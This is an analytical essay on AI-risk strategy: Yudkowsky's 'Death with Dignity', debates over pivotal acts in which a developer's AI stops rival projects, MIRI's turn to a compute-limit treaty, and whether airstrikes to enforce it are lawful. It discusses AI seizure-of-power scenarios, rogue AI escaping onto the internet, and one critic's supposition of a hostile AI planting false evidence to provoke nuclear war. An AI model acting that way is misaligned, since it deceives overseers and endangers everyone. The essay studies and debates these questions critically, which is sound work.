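Some readers found the post demoralising. One answered it with an obscenity and said that helping humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up". Another wrote that someone doomed to fail has no motivation to work on the problem and might as well pursue pleasure. But a third said the post had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer count on experts to do it.

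Yudkowsky rejected giving up, asking how it would increase the log odds of survival. Some people still took the slogan to mean giving up, and years later João (2025) wrote in *Debugging Despair ~> A bet about Satisfaction and Values* that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat to AI".

Soon after the post appeared, Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, proposed a different slogan for the same strategy. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, an out is a card that would let a losing player win, and a player who is far behind does best to plan for drawing one, however unlikely. Ladish found "play to your outs" more motivating than "dying with dignity", which reminded him of terminally ill patients ending their lives. In the comments he mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would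 fail.

Ladish denied that his slogan encouraged violence, saying that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". His readers were less sure. Nobody can list the ways to succeed with AI as a card player can often list the cards that would win the game, and people who act on the one way they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed. One reader guessed that Yudkowsky had chosen the word "dignity" for this reason, since it suggests caution.

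A commenter also noted that inventing a plan that does enormous damage is much easier than inventing one that solves the problem. A slogan that helps most readers could still do harm overall if it pushed a few towards dangerous plans. Ladish accepted the concern but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is only partly reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

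### Can a message of doom undercut its own warning?

Yudkowsky's post could also influence a few people badly. People who expect everyone to die soon have less reason to fear prison, and a killer who believes this can tell himself that his victim would have died anyway. Yudkowsky answers that humanity still has a small chance of survival, which a reckless act could reduce. Counting in bits makes that chance look worth protecting, because halving a small chance always loses about one bit. But readers who think in ordinary probabilities may not care about a fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

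They may also accept Yudkowsky's forecast of doom but not his ethics. The forecast is easy to remember, while his case for restraint takes up pages and relies on a habit of thought that he admits he failed to teach. Asked about self-proclaimed fans who do not seem safe to be around, he says he would have warned them not to try if he had known then what he knows now. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, a summary on LessWrong, simplifies the warning into advice to avoid acts that are far from normal behaviour and look bad to many people, because they probably are bad.

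Yudkowsky had considered the risk that speaking plainly would drive fools to desperation. He wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and that this hadn't particularly worked. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger, even if some of them reacted badly. His own rules allowed him to tell people what he believed, but not to reassure them falsely. He was still taking a risk on how strangers would respond, and the comments can't show whether it turned out well, because a reader who planned violence would have had good reason not to post about it.

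The argument in "Death with Dignity" that people should not abandon their ethics only to fail anyway is most persuasive to those who have no hope. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks that survival is an even bet and that one drastic act could tip the balance. For that person, gaining one bit, which doubles the odds of survival, raises the chance of survival by almost 17 percentage points, compared with a hundredth of a point for someone who starts at 1 in 10,000. A more hopeful person can therefore face a stronger temptation, and needs the older warning against trusting the feeling that a terrible act is justified.

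MIRI (2024) later reported in its April newsletter that it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Its despair about research led it to seek government action, and it made public communication and policy change its top priority.

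## Do pivotal-act proposals conflict with the warning against seizing power?

Before MIRI turned to governments, it mostly hoped that a few careful people would build a powerful AI safely and use it to protect everyone from AIs built by others. Writers at MIRI call using an AI this way a pivotal act. Critics think it looks much like the seizure of power that Yudkowsky warned against in 2008.

MIRI's definition of a pivotal act covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, whether or not it involves force. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI lets fifty researchers think 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives them time to solve alignment and coerces nobody. The difference does have to be that large, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on LessWrong, objects to stretching the term to cover anything that delays powerful AI by a few years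 or decades. In arguments about seizing power, though, a pivotal act nearly always means a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

### Why one safe AI would not be enough

MIRI (2017) outlined the idea in an appeal for donations, reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need a long, stable period to decide wisely what future it wanted. It couldn't have one while somebody might build an AI that killed everyone, so something would first have to end what MIRI called the "acute risk period". MIRI thought the most likely way was for a well-run project to build an AI that could do a few specific scientific and engineering tasks, and use the results to end the danger. The AI should have only the abilities it needed for this, because each extra one would make it harder to align. MIRI thought anyone from a small start-up to a large multinational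 collaboration might build AI this powerful.

Yudkowsky argued the point more bluntly in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans across most fields, will kill everyone. He estimates that if the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with its AI but takes care not to, five other developers will have the same ability two years later. Groups with less and less computing power will follow, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Even if each of six developers independently had an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, all six would avoid it only about 26% of the time.

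A careful developer therefore achieves little by building a weak, harmless system. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thought an agreement among the most powerful developers to hold back would only postpone the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He concluded that while only one or a few groups have AGI, "they must execute some 'pivotal act'".

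He also explains why people can't do this without a powerful AI. The developers who don't want to be stopped are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so stopping them takes abilities that neither side has yet. An AI strong enough to help would be dangerous, and he says no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. This part of the argument doesn't support drastic action by ordinary means, since it implies that such action would fail.

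Yudkowsky's example of a large enough act is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this and wouldn't want anyone to use a powerful AI this way, because aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly difficult. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be for a real pivotal act, so that readers can test a proposed safety method by asking whether it would work on an AI that strong. He also admits that he chose an example he could disown, because all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will seriously discuss, and he expected them to stay there.

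### How closely it fits the 2008 pattern

The careful developer in *AGI Ruin* closely resembles the sincere reformer of the 2008 essays. Its members think their rivals will destroy the world and that they themselves will not. They act on that judgement by using overwhelming power to end everyone else's work on AGI, without the consent of the rivals, their governments or the public. Yudkowsky expected pivotal acts to stay outside the Overton window, so anyone who accepted his argument in 2022 had to expect to act without public approval.

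*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* gives a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would bring real benefits. Humanity's survival is the largest benefit anyone could claim, so the rule most needs to hold when someone uses that as an excuse.

A pivotal act also looks like a black-swan bet. Nobody has attempted one, and *AGI Ruin* repeatedly says that humanity must align a dangerous AI correctly on the first critical try. Yudkowsky nevertheless writes that he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He meant to show that existing methods fail to meet even this low standard, and he thought the alternative was the death of nearly 8 billion. In 2008, he declined to push one person in front of a train to save five. That killing would have been deliberate, whereas the deaths from a pivotal task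 would be accidental. But he was now prepared to risk a billion lives based on a human forecast that everyone would otherwise die.

Defenders of pivotal acts can fairly answer that a careless developer also risks everyone's life without asking, so stopping it resembles defending other people from an attack. This weakens the objection about consent more than the one about bias, because the defenders still rely on their own judgement of who is careless. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, then by this argument, each should shut down the other two.

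### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI-safety researcher, criticized the idea on practical grounds in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Dozens of people had told him that an AI company should forcibly shut down the others, and at least a dozen of them were serious. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AI. But he denied that the first company to succeed must therefore attack the rest.

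Critch thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the company has to do everything itself. Before reaching AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company need not wait until the last minute and use force on its own.

He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate treating the rest of the world as an adversary. These employees would struggle to work with other institutions and, as the staff grew, would begin to distrust each other. If the company obtained a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rivals would learn of the intention from departing employees, fear for their property and safety, and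 take more risks to obtain powerful AI first.

The company would face these problems even if it never got the chance to act. Suppose it has a 5% chance of being the first to build an aligned AI, and that a pivotal act would then raise humanity's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. The intention to act adds 2.5 points on average. If it also makes rivals hurry, and this lowers the chance of survival by 3 points in the other 95% of cases, it subtracts 2.85 points on average, slightly more than it adds. With a 10% chance of being first, the intention would add 5 points and subtract only 2.7. These figures are invented, and Critch gives none of his own, so he shows that the intention does some harm but not that the harm is larger than the benefit.

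Critch agrees that humanity should develop the means to shut down hardware by force in an emergency, for instance if an AI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning it.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published that June, describes his alternative, in which many states and companies would each carry out part of a large change so that no single institution imposed all of it. His example was a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would physically shut down any computers that seemed to be running a rogue AI. He thought this approach would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else, but he did not claim that humanity would manage it.

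Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to submit. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary. Another commenter asked what would happen if a network in the United States mistakenly identified a computer in China or Russia as running a rogue AI.

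These questions show that Critch's outcome could be as coercive as a pivotal act, but they don't address his point about who should decide. When many governments must agree, each can refuse, demand evidence or notice a mistake, whereas a single company can act on a mistake that all its leaders share. But wide agreement may take too long to reach. If Yudkowsky is right about how quickly dangerous AI spreads, there would be only a year or two to reach it after the first developer succeeds.

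### Would the act leave anyone in charge?

Defenders say a pivotal act would remove one danger without making anyone a ruler. MIRI's 2017 outline supports them. It warned that anyone who rushed to lock in their own idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes, and it recommended that humanity settle such questions later, without time pressure. Some defenders acknowledge that a few people with so much power would face an enormous moral hazard. They want those people to remove the danger and then pass the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. They think anyone wise enough to solve alignment would probably be wise enough to see the temptation and guard against it.

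This makes the idea less sinister, but the reformer Yudkowsky described in 2008 didn't plan to become a tyrant either. People who believe that those who solve alignment will also resist temptation are expecting them to be exceptions, and Yudkowsky had said that this kind of expectation should carry little weight.

The act also seems unlikely to be brief. If someone destroyed every advanced chip, factories could make more, and the danger would return within years. To prevent that, the group would have to keep watching and stopping everyone else, perhaps for decades, while remaining the only people with a powerful AI. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later LessWrong post, criticises MIRI's plan of around 2013 to build a "world-altering Friendly AI", meaning one with good goals. A commenter on the post thought any such project would almost certainly leave key staff "in a position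 to grab world-altering power", and called such problems unavoidable.

### Does it help that an AI need not share the human bias?

Yudkowsky's 2008 rule about ends and means was only for humans, so defenders of a pivotal act can say that the rule doesn't apply if an AI carries out the act.

This works only if the AI makes the moral decision. Yudkowsky's exemption was for a society of AIs with well-calibrated estimates, and he added that a single AI among humans would raise other considerations, such as what the humans learned from its example. The AI that MIRI described in 2017 is a different kind of machine. It performs particular tasks and has as few abilities as possible, so people have to make most of the important decisions:

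- whether their AI is safe enough to use;
- whether the rival projects are dangerous enough to stop;
- which task the AI should perform, and when;
- what to do with the AI afterwards.

The people making these decisions have the same corrupted hardware as any other reformer. An AI that perfectly obeyed a biased instruction would make the bias more powerful. It might correct some errors of fact, such as a wrong estimate of how close a rival was to success, but the humans would still decide which questions to ask it and whether to believe the answers.

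Defenders could instead imagine an AI that judged for itself whether to act and refused if its makers were wrong. That would fit the 2008 exemption much better. But such an AI would need wide knowledge and good values, and MIRI wanted a minimal AI because it thought a more capable one would be far harder to align. Giving the AI this judgment would also weaken the defence that the act is limited, since the AI would hold the power to decide what everyone else may do. An AI that keeps more narrowly to its task leaves more of the decision to humans, and the 2008 warning applies to them in full.

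### Was it ever a plan?

The other common defence is that burning the GPUs was only meant to indicate the level of difficulty. This is correct about that particular example. *AGI Ruin* introduces it and rejects it as a plan in the same paragraph, so people who say that Yudkowsky proposed destroying the world's chips with an AI have misread him.

However, Yudkowsky is disclaiming only the size of this act, not pivotal acts in general. He adds that if burning all GPUs were the smallest act that would work, it would be the correct answer, and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it. Critch wasn't sure whether the passage was meant as advice to AI developers, but thought people could certainly read it that way. A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, did advise the groups building the most capable AI, in a LessWrong post, to aim for whichever sufficient pivotal act was easiest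 to align. Someone objected that a pivotal act requires very good judgement, and that people who choose to make AI more capable have generally shown bad judgement by doing so.

MIRI's plans for its own role in a pivotal act changed over time. Around 2013, it planned to build the AI. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up to the 2017 appeal, it said that it was not trying to develop AGI. It explained that the steps it had listed were what it would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, not its own organisational plan. It hoped to help future developers choose designs that people could align.

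Forecasting that someone else will take power, and helping them do it safely, is different from taking power oneself. But Yudkowsky explained why he thought the act was necessary, and MIRI's research was supposed to make it possible. Leaving the last step to others therefore doesn't fully exempt them from the 2008 warning.

### The turn to governments

In a communications strategy published in May, MIRI (2024) confirmed the shift to policy and public communication announced in its April newsletter, and also ranked technical governance research above technical alignment research. The difficulties of an international halt had long seemed so obvious to MIRI that it had much more hope of using an aligned AI to stop dangerous ones from spreading. It changed its mind because it had grown more pessimistic about alignment and because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously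 than it expected.

MIRI changed course because one route looked less likely to work and another more likely, not because it objected to a small group acting without consent. Even so, the change removed most of the practical conflict with the 2008 warning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had led MIRI, now thought that humans should not try to align a powerful AI until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent. On that view, nobody should be building the AI that a pivotal act requires.

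The new policy also uses an exception in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky had written that restraint by the powerful would only delay disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere, and MIRI was now asking governments to stop it. The public reaction also partly supported Critch, who had predicted that outsiders would begin to help once they saw surprising AI abilities. MIRI credited the release of ChatGPT and similar developments with making many groups readier to discuss extinction. But discussion is much less than the worldwide change Critch hoped for, and MIRI (2025) wrote that world leaders were still a long way from coordinating a response.

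Yudkowsky and MIRI continued this approach in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He called any other result "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to hire more in 2026. It reported more productive conversations with policymakers than a year earlier.

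The treaty replaces the pivotal act without refuting the argument for it. If governments failed to agree and some company learned to align a powerful AI, the 2022 argument would still support using that AI to stop the others. A LessWrong commenter observed that a pivotal act the whole world agreed on would simply be regulation, but that enforcing it in a country that had not agreed would essentially be an act of war.

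## What force would the proposed compute limits involve, and would it be lawful?

A worldwide halt to advanced AI achieves little if one country can ignore it, so anyone proposing one has to explain what should happen to a country that refuses. Yudkowsky did so in "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", which TIME published on 29 March 2023 (TIME author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*). That letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

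### What the TIME article asked for

Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs, in which developers produce a new AI by feeding it enormous amounts of data. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every GPU sold. He might have exempted AIs trained only on biology problems, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

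He wanted immediate international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he argued, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction from AI mattered more than preventing all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

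Some readers took the last remark as a call to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant a conventional strike, which the allies should carry out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. Any nuclear exchange would be started by the target country. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

Opponents have nevertheless quoted Yudkowsky as calling for "nuking datacenters" or "bombing datacenters". *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) described both quotations as fabricated. "Nuking" is false. "Bombing" describes the physical act fairly, since an airstrike on a building is a bombing, but it leaves out who would do it and when. Yudkowsky had in mind states defending a ban that already worked, not a man with a truck bomb attacking one data centre while all the others kept running.

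Press reports also varied in how closely they kept to his words. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence accurately. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is close to his view, because he put preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war and expects advanced AI to cause extinction. But readers who don't share that expectation could easily think he preferred a nuclear war to a new technology.

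Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the nuclear risk was acceptable only to someone almost certain of doom. One called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal, and another person replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war. But the 15% figure is for AI as a whole, and an airstrike removes one data centre. Suppose that data centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, which means 8 million deaths on average. If striking it has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the strike causes 20 million deaths on average, more than it prevents.

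The answer changes if tolerating one data centre would undermine the whole ban. If leaving it alone makes the ban 10 percentage points more likely to collapse, and a collapse brings a 10% risk of extinction, then leaving it alone adds 80 million expected deaths. These figures are invented, but they show how much the case for the airstrike depends on a political forecast that one exception would lead to many.

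### What the draft treaty covers

MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other countries. A technical body under the Council would run inspections and update the limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

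The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and hardware by comparison with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with advance notice and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
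| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At their full rated speed, they would perform 10²² operations in about a week, so an owner could hide a small run that ought to be reported. To train a new model above the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, the owner would have to keep the run hidden for about two years. Further training of an existing model would be easier to hide, because the chips could reach the limit on such training in about ten weeks.

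The limits are well below the amount of computing developers already use to train models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the maximum, and by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than ten times the maximum. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need only about 1/81 as much after four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips.

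Inspectors would begin with the supply chain, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Governments would also use satellites, other intelligence and reports from whistleblowers, and would offer whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. A suspected site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council had approved the inspection. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. To reduce this weakness, the draft lets each of the two use its own intelligence services to check the other.

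### When the draft would allow an attack

Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to begin. These actions could include:

- sabotage by cyberattack;
- interception or seizure of chips;
- military strikes on AI hardware;
- physical disabling of the facilities that make the work possible.

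Scher and colleagues intend force as a last resort. Except in an emergency, states would first try sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations (UN) Security Council. If one party suspected another, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A state that attacked would have to announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It would also have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

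Other provisions make an attack easier to justify than these limits suggest. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A state considering a strike would therefore need evidence of how much computing power someone was using, but not evidence that the resulting AI would be dangerous. It would still have to show the strike was necessary and proportionate.

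A critic of the TIME article imagined foreigners threatening to bomb Uganda, under a treaty it had never signed, for training an AI to cure a disease that was ravaging the country. The technical body could exempt a medical project, but Uganda would have to request the exemption from an organisation whose authority it had never accepted.

The draft also lets a single state attack without asking anyone first. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. MIRI explains that signatories need not themselves enforce the ban on outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could still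 be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Warning North Korea

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky considers what should happen if North Korea, which is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He thinks diplomats should tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that those countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If the warning failed, he thinks they should strike. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it, but he would accept the risk.

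Yudkowsky gives several reasons for naming the airstrike openly. Many treaties go unenforced, and he wanted to make clear that this one must be enforced. He also expected the same critics to call him naive if he left enforcement out. Most importantly, countries can avoid an attack only if they know what would provoke it. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness, and says a similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

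These examples support giving clear warnings, but they don't show that the threatened attack would be lawful. Britain had promised to defend Poland from invasion, and the coalition that fought Iraq was freeing Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded. In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea has stolen some chips and built a data centre, but it has not attacked anyone.

### What the UN Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against each other. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a state's threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A public warning to North Korea could therefore break the Charter even if no strike followed. Article 2(4) applies to states, so Yudkowsky does not break it by recommending such a warning, but a government that followed his advice would need a legal basis for the strike.

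A state may use force on another state's territory with the other government's consent. Without consent, it must generally be acting in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues still rely on the article, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much harm, that states may have to act before it exists. Abecassis, one of the agreement's drafters, presents it as a "defensive military coalition", but a group of states has no wider right of self-defence than the state it is defending.

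Many lawyers accept that a state can also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite an American diplomatic letter of 1841, which said the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The draft treaty allows force against someone who "imminently intends to conduct" forbidden AI work, even though the catastrophe might come years later or never.

Defenders can reply that once a superintelligence is about to attack, nobody will be able to stop it. The American and British governments have made a related argument that a state facing terrorism may consider whether it will get another chance to prevent an attack. But that argument concerns people who plan to attack, and a company or government that trains an AI for profit or medicine has no such plan. If Yudkowsky is right, it is making a fatal mistake about the risk to itself as well.

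The closer comparison is with an accident, the grounding of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil. International lawyers often cite this as an example of necessity, a defence for a state that breaks a rule because it has no other way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. But the wreck was in international waters, and a data centre would usually be on another country's territory. On the usual view, necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state.

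Chapter VII of the Charter offers a much firmer legal basis. If the Security Council decides that something threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the decision. In 1990 the Council authorised the force that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Its decisions bind all UN members, including those that have refused to join a particular treaty. In 2004 it ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and it could make similar rules for AI chips.

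Yudkowsky's plan is meant to work even without this kind of agreement. He said in 2023 that it would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily, and that the allies might need to act even if Russia refused. Russia could veto any Security Council resolution authorising them to act. It used its veto in 2024 to end the work of the experts who monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, so a veto is a real risk in his example. The draft treaty lists an appeal to the Council among the steps before force, but does not require states to refrain from force if the Council refuses.

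### Osirak and the countries that built the bomb

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum knew of no treaty that allowed its members to attack a non-member that hadn't attacked first. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only the states that sign them, and called his proposal extraordinary. The draft treaty authorises force against non-members acting "in violation of" its articles, but a country can't violate a treaty it never joined. The members also can't make such a strike lawful by agreeing to it among themselves, because the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

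Some defenders compared the airstrike to police arresting a murderer. The comparison shows why a ban needs enforcement, but police act under a government with authority over everyone in its territory, whether or not they agree with the law. An alliance has no such authority over countries outside it. Another defender thought a country that flagrantly built biological weapons would face retaliation, possibly military, even if it had never joined the convention against them. That might well happen, but the convention provides only for a complaint to the Security Council.

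Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The commenter replied that the bombing had been unlawful, although he thought Israel had been right to do it. The UN Security Council had unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The precedent also reverses the proposed roles of treaty members and outsiders, because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, and Israel did not. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the programme into hiding.

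Scher and colleagues mention several later cases:

- the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors;
- Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel;
- the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

These cases make the draft treaty's threat more believable, because they show that powerful states do attack weapons programmes, but they don't make the threat lawful. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the 1998 bombing, but Russia and China disagreed. The 2025 strikes also met strong legal objections.

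Data centres may already have become targets in war. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), an issue of an automatically generated newsletter, reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a third was hit in Bahrain. Even if this is accurate, the title overstates the legal effect of the strikes, because one country can't make a type of building a legitimate target by attacking it. Under the laws of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. These rules cover how states fight, not whether a state may start fighting because it objects to the AI being trained in a data centre.

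Critics also point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no treaty authorised bombing them. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions but did not authorise an attack. The critics ask why the world should bomb a country for building a data centre when it tolerated four new nuclear powers.

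Scher and colleagues answer that one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons. The world has survived four exceptions to the rule on nuclear weapons, but it might not survive four countries building superintelligence. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, the combined risk would be about 34%. Yudkowsky finds the same history more hopeful. He notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading everywhere, but countries slowed the spread without one.

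Both answers are reasons for governments to want a stronger rule than the one for nuclear weapons, but they don't show that such a rule already exists. History also gives reason for caution about evidence, since the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. One critic imagined a hostile AI planting false evidence of hidden GPU clusters to provoke a nuclear war.

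### Which versions would be lawful

Most enforcement of the compute limits would not involve bombing. The United States and China lead the world in AI, so they could cover much of the most advanced work by shutting down data centres on their own territory under their own laws. Attacks abroad are harder to justify.

| Action | Position under present law |
|---|---|
| Closing a data centre or seizing chips at home | Lawful if the country's own laws allow it |
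| Export controls, visa bans and sanctions against outsiders | Mostly lawful, subject to trade agreements |
| Striking a data centre at the request of the government whose territory it is on | Generally lawful |
| Striking with Security Council authority | Lawful, even against a country outside the treaty |
| Striking a treaty member that agreed in advance but now objects | Disputed |
| Striking an outsider without Council authority, alone or as a coalition | Unlawful unless it meets the test for self-defence |

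Many governments would treat a cyberattack that destroyed equipment as a use of force, but they disagree about sabotage that only deletes data or interrupts training.

Self-defence could cover an extreme case in which a government was about to release a superintelligence as a weapon. It would not cover a strike on the North Korean data centre Yudkowsky describes without much more evidence of an attack. If the United States and China carried out that strike, it would be lawful if the Security Council approved it, and otherwise it would almost certainly be a unilateral act, however clearly they had announced it.

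To allow such strikes without the Security Council's approval, supporters would have to change the law. They could seek to amend the UN Charter, but two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, would have to ratify the amendment, so Russia could block that too. Governments could also try to establish a new customary rule by openly claiming a right to strike and persuading other countries to accept it. Until enough countries did, states that acted on the rule would be breaking the law.

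## Does the distinction between lawful force and unilateral acts answer the charge?

Current law forbids most of the airstrikes that a treaty's members might want to make on countries outside the treaty, but advocates can campaign to change the law. They say such a campaign is a different kind of act from those Yudkowsky warned against in 2008. He told individuals not to break serious rules for a good cause, whereas someone campaigning for compute limits asks governments to make a new rule and enforce it.

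### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky defends this distinction most fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He begins with the American humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, because people who refuse to pay are fined, then jailed, and finally shot if they try to escape. As a child, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence. He still thinks that law rests on force, and he grants that a bullet makes the same hole when someone in uniform fires it. But he now thinks it matters a great deal whether people can avoid that force, as they can in a well-run state by learning the rules and paying their taxes.

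Lawful force also comes from a few sources, such as a person's country, state, county and city, so most people can learn what is demanded of them. Nobody can do that with the private rules of every stranger who might turn violent.

Yudkowsky wants legal force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government meets this standard only if people know the law and obey it, so that it never has to use the force it threatened. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would require very little of nearly everyone, since hardly anybody plans to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. He applies the same standard to Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, whose house someone had just attacked with a petrol bomb. He thinks Altman should have to fear force only from the governments he already lives under, and only if he breaks a law he knows about.

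Yudkowsky doesn't claim that predictable force is always just. A tax that takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest is unjust even if the peasant can predict it.

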